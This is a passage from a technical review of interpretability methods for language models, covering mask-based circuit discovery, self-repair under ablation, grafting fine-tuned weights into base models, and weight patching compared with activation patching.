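Cao and colleagues used these masks as an alternative to ordinary probes, which can learn a task themselves instead of finding it in the model. They searched BERT, an early language model, for subnetworks that perform grammatical tasks, then repeated the search after resetting everything above the word embeddings to random values. The subnetworks for identifying grammatical dependencies between words scored 86.9 in the trained model and 54.3 in the reset one. Those for tagging parts of speech scored 93.4 and 87.5, so most of that performance did not depend on what BERT had learned above its embeddings. The weights kept by the masks were spread evenly across the layers of the reset model, but in the trained model they clustered by task, with parts of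 speech in the lowest layers, then dependencies, then the names of people and places.

If a subnetwork can still perform a task after the other weights are removed, its weights are sufficient for that task. This does not show that the intact model uses them for it, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for weights that predict the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, a billion-weight language model, they needed only 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings. The subnetwork's errors had a correlation of 0.959 with those of a table of word-pair frequencies, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The search also partly succeeded in models with random weights. Chang and Bergen therefore ablated the subnetworks in the trained models to test whether they were necessary, and the models' predictions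 became drastically worse.

Masks can also cover the connections between components. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues give the connection from component j to component i a mask z, so that i receives:

z × (j's output on the prompt) + (1 − z) × (j's output on a corrupted prompt)

This again requires the second prompt that other ablations avoid, but it lets training weigh all the connections together. On the task with John and Mary in GPT-2 small, the method matched an earlier search that tests connections one by one, with 2.65 times fewer connections. It also recovered the known circuits of two small transformers that the researchers had compiled from written programs.

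Bhaskar and colleagues then used edge pruning to study how CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million connections, solves true-or-false logic puzzles. When the prompt gave only an instruction, 1,041 connections were enough for 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included worked examples, 1,464 connections gave 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 connections, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in much the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation.

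The size of a circuit also depends on what replaces everything outside it. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, Li and Janson found that replacing the rest with optimal constants left 62% less error than using means and 88% less than using resampled values. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) trains the masks and these constants together.

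Other recent methods change what the masks cover or the objective used to train them. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) trains masks for blocks, heads and neurons in one search. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) masks weights and connections together and adds a penalty if the discarded part of the model does better than guessing. This makes the search less likely to leave a duplicate route outside the circuit. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) fits a mask for each attention head twice, once with a penalty that favours keeping heads and once with one that favours removing them. A head that is kept both times helps the task, and one that is removed both times interferes with it. A head is irrelevant if it is kept when the penalty favours keeping heads and removed when it favours removing them.

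### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for a missing component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this on 1,209 factual prompts in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers recompute their outputs. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, although the researchers had expected it to be at least as large because the replacement might also disrupt later layers.

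The later layers compensated in two ways. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18, for example, the attention block in layer 20 added more to the answer's logit than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which researchers had suspected was the cause.

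Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define it as:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

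Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the right token's logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and the rest grows by 2%, the new logit is (10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. Neurons that normally cancel some of the head's contribution account for another part of the effect. If a head adds 1 to the logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

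Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of an opposition that was already there. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They shifted those neurons step by step from their normal values towards their values for the opposite verdict, and measured the contributions of 81 units in later layers. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly. In 52 cases the contribution rose as the original signal weakened, with no sign of a threshold at which a backup switched on.

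Their analysis also shows why an ablation can be a different intervention on each prompt. Suppose a neuron outputs 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. On a scale where the normal value is 1, the neutral value is 0 and the opposite value is −1, setting the neuron to zero puts it at −2, well beyond the value for a false statement. If the outputs on another pair of statements are 5 and 3, zero ablation puts the neuron at −4.

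Ahmad and colleagues mainly tested one task, which has a one-word answer. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both less opposition and more backup from the remaining components when ten heads that retrieve information are removed one by one from Pythia-410M. Under either explanation, ablating a single component understates its contribution to the intact model.

Ablating components together can reveal effects that ablating them one at a time misses. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 small's three main name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

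Testing every pair of the model's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations, and larger groups would take far more. Gong and colleagues start from a known set S and score each other head u by how much its importance grows:

score of u = effect of ablating u after removing S − effect of ablating u in the intact model

They prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component when components are tested individually in the intact model. Their score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that leaves S in place. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads were missing. The method requires the researcher to know S in advance. For other mechanisms, its scores agreed only weakly with direct measurements of repair,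 with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

### Necessity without a source

A large drop after an ablation is evidence that the behaviour needs the component, at least when the rest of the model is unchanged. The evidence is stronger if the drop persists when an optimal constant replaces the component's output, which limits spoofing, and if performance on unrelated text changes little. A small drop proves little, because other components may act as backups, and joint ablation can rule out only the backups that the researcher includes.

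Even clear evidence that a component is necessary does not show whether it is a source or a relay. In the two-part network from the discussion of patching, the output is g × w. Training raised the source's weight w from 0 to 1 but left the relay's weight g at 1. Setting either weight to zero in the tuned model reduces the output from 1 to 0, so both parts look necessary, and any mask that preserves the output must keep both.

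Before fine-tuning, w was 0 and g was 1, so zeroing g removes something that the base model already had. Returning each weight to its earlier value would instead make the output fall to 0 for w and stay at 1 for g. Masking the changes from fine-tuning, rather than the weights themselves, makes use of this difference.

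## Moving fine-tuned weights into the original model

Fine-tuning trains a base model further, changing its weights but not its architecture. So if the base and tuned models answer the same prompt differently, the difference must come from the changed weights. Copying some of those weights into the base model shows whether they are enough to produce the new behaviour.

If θ stands for all the weights of a model, a graft adds part of the change from fine-tuning to the base model:

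θ_graft = θ_base + γ × (θ_tuned − θ_base)

The mask γ has a 1 for each weight to copy from the tuned model and a 0 for each weight to keep from the base model. Suppose three weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 1.0 in the base model and 0.3, −0.5 and 0.4 in the tuned model. The mask (1, 0, 0) gives 0.3, −0.5 and 1.0. Changing the second entry of the mask to 1 would make no difference, because fine-tuning didn't change that weight.

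A researcher can also copy all the fine-tuned weights except a chosen set into the original model. If the behaviour still appears, it did not require the changes to that set.

Grafting fine-tuned weights into the base model locates only what fine-tuning added. If the base model could already do the task, there is no difference in performance for the graft to recover. The method also misses any component that the behaviour depends on but that fine-tuning left unchanged. It is useful for finding what training altered, but it does not fully explain how the tuned model produces its answer.

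### Finding a small set of weights to copy

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues introduced this kind of grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) to find out how few weights were enough to produce a newly learned skill. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an early language model with about 100 million weights, on 13 classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

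The obvious candidates are the weights that moved furthest during fine-tuning, but small sets chosen this way performed poorly. Panigrahi and colleagues used them only as a starting mask, γ₀, and gave each weight a trainable number S that can reverse the initial choice:

γ = γ₀ × (1 − sigmoid(S)) + (1 − γ₀) × sigmoid(S)

A weight stays inside or outside the starting mask, γ₀, if its sigmoid(S) is close to 0, and switches if it is close to 1. Every S starts low, so the search begins at γ₀. Gradient descent then adjusts the S values to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task, while the original and fine-tuned weights stay fixed. Stopping after 100 steps keeps the number of switches small.

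With 4,096 training examples per class, grafting at most 0.01% of the weights (fewer than 8,500) preserved at least 95% of the tuned model's score on every task. The average score fell from 92.0 to 91.3 on tasks with one sentence and from 84.3 to 80.9 on tasks that compare two sentences. With 64 examples per class, the losses were sometimes larger. For example, accuracy at sorting questions by type fell from 93.1% to 86.8%.

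The 95% figure is the grafted score divided by the tuned score. It is higher than a recovery score would be because it doesn't subtract the base model's score. On QNLI, a task that asks whether a passage answers a question, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the tuned model 88.0%, a ratio of 96%. If the base model scored 50% by guessing, the recovery score would be 34.7 / 38.0, or 0.91.

The grafted weights also depend on the base model around them. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the remaining weights to zero instead of their base values, the model failed even when the mask kept 90% of the weights. A graft is therefore a small correction to a working model, whereas a subnetwork found by ordinary masking has to do the task without the weights outside the mask.

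The grafted model matched the tuned model's accuracy but behaved differently. On QNLI, the tuned model was overconfident, with an average gap of 10.2 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the grafted model. When the researchers tested the QNLI models on SNLI, a different set of sentence pairs, the grafted model scored 80.1% and the tuned model 62.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that the graft captures the core skill without the quirks of the training data. The differences also mean that changes to the other 99.99% of the weights affected the tuned model's outputs.

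The size of the graft needed to carry a skill depended on the training method. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. After fine-tuning with AdamW, a widely used alternative, the researchers found no small graft that worked well unless they had penalised the total size of the weight changes. But a model trained with AdamW on several tasks at once had small working grafts without the penalty. GPT-2 small, fine-tuned without AdamW, needed a graft of 0.05% of its weights, five times the share needed in RoBERTa.

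Learning a mask is itself a form of training, so Panigrahi and colleagues checked whether a learned mask is specific to its task. They fine-tuned one model on eight tasks together and learned a separate mask for each task. The masks overlapped little. Grafting the weights for one task mostly helped that task and closely related ones, such as tasks on two kinds of review. Combining the masks for a group of tasks retained about 70% of the gain on that group and did little for unrelated tasks.

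### A simpler mask

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, wanted to merge several tuned models into one without their changes interfering. They dropped the starting mask from the formula and trained S to minimise:

task loss of (θ_base + sigmoid(S) × (θ_tuned − θ_base)) + λ × sum of sigmoid(S)

The second term is a sparsity penalty, so the search no longer relies on early stopping to keep the graft small. After training, each mask value is rounded to 0 or 1.

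Copying 1% of the tuned weights into RoBERTa gave an average score of 80.4 across 12 language tasks, about 99% of the tuned average of 81.1. When He and colleagues used the earlier mask instead, the average was 80.1. The new mask had a larger advantage in an image classifier, where it scored 89.5% and the earlier one 87.1%, compared with 90.5% for the tuned models.

The results were weaker in GPT-2 XL, where He and colleagues trained the masks on datasets that only resembled the tests. The graft fully recovered performance on school science questions, but the score on a test of truthfulness fell from 48.8% to 43.6%.

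The two methods also selected different kinds of weights in RoBERTa. Panigrahi et al. found most of theirs in the value matrices of attention, the first matrix of each MLP and the rescaling steps between blocks, while He et al. found most of theirs in the rescaling steps alone. The regions differed greatly in size, so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that several sets of changes may each be sufficient for a skill, so one learned mask should not be treated as the skill's unique location.

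Masks can also undo changes to a model's weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues trained a single mask over weights that two fact-editing methods had altered. It reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and more than 70% of edits held out for testing. The methods therefore seem to rely on many of the same weights whichever fact they change.

### Changing the weights from token to token

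An ordinary graft uses the copied weights at every token. If a tuned model has learned who starred with whom, an ordinary graft can't show whether the new weights do their work while the model reads the actor's name or just before it gives the answer. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, developed dynamic weight grafting to separate these cases. Its mask depends on both the component c and the token position t:

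weights of c at token t = tuned weights if γ_c(t) = 1, base weights if γ_c(t) = 0

One of the synthetic facts is that Molly Hagan and Patrick Dempsey starred together in an invented film called *The Goal*. To test the prompt "Molly Hagan starred in a movie with", a researcher might use the tuned weights only for the tokens of "Molly Hagan". The model stores the attention keys and values for those tokens. The researcher then restores the base weights and runs the rest of the prompt. At "with", the base model's attention heads can still read the keys and values that the tuned weights computed for the name.

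In the graft, each tuned component receives the residual stream that the mixed model has produced so far and adds its own output. Activation patching would instead overwrite the stream, which could copy in a finished answer from the tuned model. So if grafting the tuned weights at the last token restores the answer, those weights must have supplied it themselves or extracted it from what the base weights provided.

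Nief and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, which have between 1.2 and 2.8 billion weights. They built three datasets of 1,000 synthetic film records each. The first paired real actors in invented films, the second used invented actors and invented films, and the third shuffled real actors among real films, so that fine-tuning had to override facts the model had already learned. They turned each record into training text with five article-style templates and five shorter ones, including questions and answers, which produced just under 10,000 examples per dataset.

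The main tests used the invented films with real actors. An answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most probable next tokens.

### Enrichment and recall

The first experiments switched all the weights at a position together. Unless stated otherwise, the grafted positions also used the tuned model's initial token vectors, while the final step that turns the stream into token scores came from the base model. The results for the prompt ending in "with" were:

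| Positions using tuned weights | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor and last token | Equal or close to the tuned model in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| First actor only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the last token | Near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| Everything except the first actor | Better than the last token alone, except in Gemma |
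| Everything except the first actor and last token | Near zero in all four models |

The fully tuned Gemma scored 100%, and the base models scored close to zero, so 53% corresponds to a recovery score of about 0.53.

Nief and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned facts can reach the output by two routes. In enrichment, the tuned weights add information about the co-star to the stream while the model processes the first actor's name, and the base model's weights can then extract that information at the last token. In recall, the base weights, which were not trained on the invented film, process the name, and the tuned weights still produce the co-star at the last token.

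The behaviour recovered fully in the first row but hardly at all in the last, where every position except the two main ones had tuned weights. Tuned weights at the verb or the word "movie" therefore cannot produce the answer on their own, and at least one of the two main positions needs them. Which position needs them differs between models. In Gemma, Llama 3 and Pythia, the behaviour almost disappeared without tuned weights at the last token, but GPT-2 XL could still answer some prompts without them.

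The two routes also work better together than one would expect from their separate scores. In GPT-2 XL, enrichment alone reached 28% and recall alone was weak, but combining them nearly restored the tuned model's accuracy. One explanation is that the tuned weights at the last token are better than the base weights at extracting the information that the tuned weights add at the name.

Pythia and GPT-2 XL show signs of another path. Both did much better with tuned weights everywhere except the first actor than with tuned weights only at the last token. The positions in between apparently contribute, even though they can't produce the answer on their own. Nief and colleagues suggest that these positions may extract information from an enriched name and pass it on, but they did not test this.

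The first test prompt ends in the "with" of "starred with", so recall might have depended on that word rather than on the end of the prompt. Nief and colleagues therefore also tested a question whose answer begins "An actor named", and recall again took place at the last token. They also tested a prompt that included the film's title. Using tuned weights only at the title was not enough, but using them at both the title and the last token improved accuracy over the last token alone in all four models.

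The pattern was similar for invented actors and for the shuffled real films. It also held in a less artificial test, where Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, and on five rewordings of each article. Grafting the tuned weights at the first actor and last token nearly restored full performance, while grafting everything else did no better than the base model. Each route alone was weaker than it had been with the synthetic data. Gemma's original training data may have included some information about the films, even though they were released later.

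### Narrowing recall to particular matrices

Position grafts switch every component at a token, so they do not show which matrices carry the fact. Comparing a tuned model with its base does not show this either, because fine-tuning teaches the model both how to complete sentences about co-stars and who the co-stars are.

Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to separate learning the form of a task from learning the answer. The reversal curse is the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't name A when the prompt starts with B. They trained a task model on each pair of actors in only one order and a relation model on both orders. When the prompt gives the names in the order the task model didn't see, both models have learned the form of the task, but only the relation model has learned the answer.

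They then copied weights from the relation model into the task model at the last token. In Gemma and Llama 3, copying W_O (the output matrix of the attention heads) and the MLP blocks worked almost as well as copying all the attention and MLP weights. Copying these weights only in the last quarter of the layers still recovered most of the tuned performance. Copying the MLP blocks without W_O lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. GPT-2 XL and Pythia had much weaker recall to begin with.

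So the changes to W_Q, W_K and W_V, which determine where a head attends and what information it reads, seem to matter little once the model has learned the task. Nief and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes W_O so that its output triggers the late MLP blocks to produce the co-star's name. The grafts support the importance of these matrices but don't test whether they work together in this way, and Nief and colleagues did not try to interpret what the matrices compute.

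A second experiment combined weights from three models, most of them from the base model. At the last token, in the second half of the layers, the researchers inserted W_O and the MLP blocks from the relation model and the other attention matrices from the task model. They then tried inserting different components of the task model at the first actor's name. Inserting the task model's attention weights there recovered much of the performance, so the recall route also appears to depend on how the model processes the name.

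Nief and colleagues go further and describe this attention as required for recall. That is hard to reconcile with the 53% that Gemma reached with only base weights at the name. However, Gemma used all the tuned weights in every layer at the last token in that test, which may have compensated for the base weights at the name. A safer conclusion is that the hybrid needs task-trained attention at the name to work well.

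The task model was also trained on the two actors together, in the opposite order, so its attention weights might carry some information about the pair even though the model cannot use it to answer. A task model trained on different actors would rule this out.

### Why knocking out attention gives a different answer

Earlier experiments suggested a larger role for attention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used attention knockout, which blocks information from passing from one token position to another. They concluded that MLP blocks in the lower layers build a detailed representation of the subject, and that attention later extracts the requested property from it. Knocking out attention damaged the answer more than knocking out the MLP blocks.

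Knocking out attention removes everything it does, including moving information to the last token, which both the base and tuned models depend on. Swapping in the task model's W_Q, W_K and W_V keeps that function and removes only what the relation model learned in addition. So attention can be essential for an answer even if most of its weights contain nothing specific to the new fact.

The findings on W_O conflict less than the contrast between "attention" and "MLP" suggests, because W_O belongs to the attention block and knocking out the block removes it too. Geva and colleagues also report that attention blocks often store links between subjects and their properties in their weights, which fits the finding that W_O matters. However, the facts they studied came from the original training, and a model may store those differently from facts it learns in brief fine-tuning. They add that blocking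 attention in one layer does not stop information that moved between positions in an earlier layer.

Results also vary with the model and the training data. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way* (2025) found that in Qwen and DeepSeek models, which Nief and colleagues did not test, early attention layers contributed more than MLP blocks to recall at the last token of the subject. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) studied models trained on a mixture of examples that state facts and examples that ask for them. The weights that both kinds relied on were concentrated in a few attention heads, and ablating those heads reduced recall by 90%. Like a knockout, this ablation removes whatever the heads pass on as well as anything stored in their weights.

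### Small models, lenient scoring and untested combinations

The largest model that Nief and colleagues grafted has 2.8 billion weights, far fewer than current leading models, and they note that larger models may handle new facts differently. The balance between the routes varied even among their four models, with Gemma and Llama 3 better at recall and GPT-2 XL better at enrichment. The models differ in age, depth, training data and attention design, so the experiments can't show which of these differences caused the variation.

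Top-5 accuracy makes the individual routes look stronger than they would be in use. In one example from Gemma with tuned weights only at the first actor, the correct token, "Robert", had a probability of 1.6%, behind "a" at 36.5%, "an" at 15.1% and "the" at 9.1%. In another, with tuned weights only at the last token, the correct token, "Uta", had a probability of 0.8%, while "John" had 90.1%. Both counted as successes because the correct token was in the top five. Nief and colleagues chose this measure because the prompts allow several reasonable continuations, such as the film's title, and because a name can begin with different tokens. When they required the correct token to rank first, the overall pattern remained, but the individual routes were weaker.

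The strength of each route also depends on how intensively the model was fine-tuned. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tenth of the learning rate, and mixed ordinary web text and film reviews into the training data. The same positions mattered, but enrichment alone and recall alone each recovered less. Some of the redundancy in the main results may therefore come from training hard on many near-identical sentences.

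All the test prompts ask for the co-star directly. To answer a question about where Molly Hagan's co-star was born, the model would have to find the co-star and then use the name to find the birthplace. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can quickly memorise new facts and still fail to use them in later reasoning. A route that lets the model answer the direct question may help little with the two-step one.

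There are too many possible grafts to test them all. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each with four main attention matrices and three MLP matrices, for a total of 112. Choosing between base and tuned weights for each matrix at each token of a seven-token prompt means 784 choices and about 10²³⁶ combinations. Nief and colleagues tested a small selection based on plausible positions and components. They acknowledge that changes could cancel each other in some combinations and that they may have missed other ways of recovering the answer.

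Every partial graft also combines weights that were never trained together. In the earlier network of one source and one relay, where the output is g × w, suppose the base model again has w = 0 and g = 1, but fine-tuning changes them to w = −1 and g = −1. The tuned output is 1 because the negative signs cancel. Grafting only w gives an output of −1 and a recovery score of −1, even though the change in w is essential. The grafted source produces a negative signal, and the base model's relay passes it on without reversing the sign.

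Real models fine-tuned from the same starting point seem to remain more compatible than this, since grafts at two positions restored nearly all of the tuned accuracy. The mismatch may still have some effect. Nief and colleagues found that grafted models sometimes gave most of their probability to common words such as "the". They suggest that a confused mixture of signals makes the model fall back on words that are frequent in any context. A graft's low score may therefore mean either that the copied weights do not contain the new fact or that the base weights around them cannot use it.

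## Weight patching compared with activation patching

Weight patching copies the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from a tuned model into its base model and measures how much of the behaviour returns. The prompt stays the same. The copied weights apply at every token, whereas dynamic weight grafting can switch them from one token to the next. Sun and colleagues introduced the method in April 2026 to distinguish source components from relay components. They also ran activation patching on the same models and prompts, so readers can compare the two kinds of score directly.

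Training changes nearly all of a model's weights, so listing the changed weights would not locate a behaviour. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that all 291 weight tensors (matrices and vectors) differed. Most of those changes may be unrelated to the behaviour under study, so researchers have to test each one for its effect.

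### A yardstick for open-ended answers

Sun and colleagues studied instruction following with IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. They used six of its tasks: writing in capital letters, avoiding commas, adding a title, dividing the answer into sections, putting it in quotation marks, and highlighting a given number of passages. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B.

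These tasks have no single right token to score. For example, an answer in capitals can begin with almost any word, and the model has to keep following the instruction until the answer ends. Removing the instruction from the prompt is also a problem, because the new prompt calls for a different answer. Sun and colleagues therefore measure whether the model has formed a particular internal state that represents the instruction.

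To find that state, they run the tuned model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include the instruction. At a fixed token position, they compute:

v = average of (residual stream with the instruction − residual stream without it)

The subtraction removes most of what the two prompts share, so v mainly reflects the instruction. Each layer gives a different v. Sun and colleagues add each one to the base model's stream at the layer it came from, and keep the layer where the base model then follows the instruction most often. This was layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model, 20 of 32 in the next and 27 of 40 in the largest.

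The amount of v they add depends on the prompt. If the tuned model's stream contains 12 units of v on average and the base model's contains 4, they add 8. With this addition, the base models came close to the tuned models on all six tasks, and the 3B model slightly outperformed its tuned version at adding titles and avoiding commas. So the base models could already carry out these instructions when given a suitable signal. They mainly lacked a way to produce that signal from the prompt.

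The metric, F, is the similarity between v and the model's residual stream at the chosen layer and position. Sun and colleagues used half of the data to find v and the other half to test components, and got similar results when they used the same data for both.

### Swapping one component at a time

For a neuron, weight patching copies the gate column, the up column and the down row. For a head, it copies only W_Q and W_O, because heads in the 3B and 8B models share their key and value matrices in groups of three or four.

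With F as the measure, the recovery score of a component c is:

score of c = average of [F(base model with c's tuned weights) − F(base model)] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)]

For activation patching, Sun and colleagues run both models on the same prompt, copy the component's activation from the tuned model into the base model's run, and calculate the score in the same way. Unlike causal tracing, this method uses no corrupted prompt. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) also copies activations between a base and a tuned model, but a whole layer at a time.

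Components after the yardstick layer cannot affect F, so for these Sun and colleagues measure the KL divergence between the tuned model's next-token probabilities and the patched model's. The score is the share of the original divergence that the patch removes.

### Estimating the scores with gradients

Llama-2-13B has 552,960 MLP neurons, and exact weight patching needs a separate altered model for each one. Sun and colleagues therefore adapt the gradient shortcut from attribution patching:

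estimated score of c = average of [sum over c's weights of (tuned weight − base weight) × ∂F/∂weight] / [F(tuned model) − F(base model)]

One backward pass through the base model per prompt gives the gradients for every weight. Suppose training changed a component's two weights by 0.02 and −0.01, and their gradients are 3 and −1. The estimated change in F is 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.07. If F differs by 0.50 between the models, the component's score is 0.07 / 0.50 = 0.14.

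To check the estimates, Sun and colleagues compared the 20 highest-ranked heads and the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons under the exact and estimated scores. The figures are averages over the six tasks, and the times are for three consumer graphics cards:

| Model and component | Overlap with exact ranking | Time for exact scores | Time for estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, heads | 66% | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
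| 8B, heads | 68% | 18 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 13B, heads | 66% | 52 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 3B, neurons | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| 8B, neurons | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| 13B, neurons | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

Choosing 1,000 neurons at random would give an overlap of less than 1%, so the estimates are much better than chance, though they miss about half of the top neurons in the two larger models. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the drop in overlap is a reason to be cautious about using the shortcut on much larger models.

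The main results for neurons depend on the accuracy of the estimates. Sun and colleagues ran exact weight patching mostly on heads, and on neurons only for this comparison. The claim that weight patching points to early neurons is therefore based on estimated scores, although later experiments tested groups of those neurons by copying their weights.

### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, activation patching scored heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons highest, while weight patching scored neurons in the early layers highest. The two methods had few top-scoring components in common, and the pattern was similar in all three models. The maps of scores stabilised with about 50 prompts.

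The result does not seem to depend on the metric. Sun and colleagues found nearly the same heads and neurons when they repeated the capital-letters analysis in Llama-3.1-8B with KL divergence instead of similarity to v.

Other comparisons have also found that activations and weights identify different parts of a model as important. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a general and a mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B. It selected the 1% of channels (single coordinates of the model's internal vectors) whose activations differed most and the 1% whose weights differed most. The two sets overlapped by only 3.8–5.6%.

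The size of a weight change is a poor substitute for a weight-patching score. A small change in an early layer can have a large effect if many later components respond to it, while a large change in a late layer may serve some other behaviour. The estimated score includes the gradient to account for this difference between size and effect. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the largest weight changes in the late layers of two OLMo 2 models, but this need not contradict the result about early neurons.

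Sun and colleagues also ranked neurons using only their gate, up or down weights and compared each ranking with the one based on all three. The gate and up rankings each matched much of the full ranking, while the down ranking matched it much less. Copying neurons chosen by their gate and up weights together restored the most behaviour. Training therefore seems to have mattered more for what these neurons respond to than for what they add to the residual stream.

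The neurons were partly specific to each task. When Sun and colleagues copied the 2,000 top-ranked early neurons for one task into the base model, recovery was usually greatest on that task, but there was also some recovery on other tasks.

### Removing and restoring the top components

A difference between two rankings does not show what the components do. Sun and colleagues therefore ablated the top-ranked components in the tuned model, and separately copied their tuned weights into the base model. On the capital-letters task, they found:

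| Components | Effect of ablation | Effect of copying into the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads before the yardstick layer, ranked by activation patching | Sharp drop | Little recovery |
| Neurons before it, ranked by weight patching | Larger drop | Much more recovery |
| Heads after it | Some are important | Little recovery |
| Neurons after it | Rapid collapse | Large recovery |

Ablating a fairly small number of the early neurons could make performance collapse suddenly, even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. The effects of the late neurons accumulated more gradually, and their weights aligned with tokens related to the task.

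The results were similar for the title task in all three Llama models. The contrast between heads and neurons also held on the capital-letters task in Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, where Sun and colleagues did not separate early components from late ones. When they copied only the top 5% of components into the base model in the Llama experiments, those chosen by weight patching restored more of the behaviour than those chosen by activation patching.

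Sun and colleagues interpret these results as a sequence in which early neurons produce the signal that represents the instruction, middle-layer heads gather it and pass it on, and late neurons turn it into text. As further evidence that the heads route information, they report that the most important heads in the tuned model paid much more attention to the instruction than the same heads in the base model or random heads in the tuned model.

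That last result fits a relay imperfectly. Sun and colleagues used weight patching to choose the heads whose attention pattern they checked in the larger models. These heads ranked highly because copying their own tuned weights helped to restore v, so training seems to have stored part of the new behaviour in their weights, though they may well route information too.

### Tracing back from the heads

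If early neurons supply the signal that middle-layer heads pass on, it should be possible to start from the heads and find the same neurons. Sun and colleagues took the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest. For each one, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the head's input would raise F the most, which they call the head's need. They then estimated how far the change in each earlier neuron's weights pushed the head's input in that direction:

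link = sum over the neuron's weights of (tuned weight − base weight) × ∂(head's input · need)/∂weight

They selected the 200 neurons with the strongest links to each head and compared them with the top neurons from weight patching. The overlap, averaged over the tasks and all 20 heads, was 0.35 in the 3B model, 0.34 in the 8B model and 0.37 in the 13B model. It averaged 0.54 to 0.57 for the best-matching head on each task. The overlap varied by task, from 0.21 for highlighting passages in the 8B model to 0.51 for capital letters in the 3B model.

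An overlap of a third is far above chance, since each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. But the two lists are not independent, because both come from multiplying the same weight changes by gradients of the same metric. By the chain rule, a neuron's effect on F through a particular head is one part of its total effect on F, so a neuron with a high overall score will tend to have strong links as well. Some overlap would be likely even if the 20 heads had no special role, and tracing back from random heads in the same layers would show how much.

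Copying the early neurons' weights gives the stronger evidence that they are sources. The links show a plausible route from those neurons to the heads.

### Merging models with the scores

Sun and colleagues also used the scores to merge models. They started with three models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B, one each for instructions, mathematics and code. Simple merging averages the three sets of weight changes everywhere. Sun and colleagues instead decide for each head and neuron how much to take from each model:

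share of model k at component c = k's score at c / sum of all the models' scores at c

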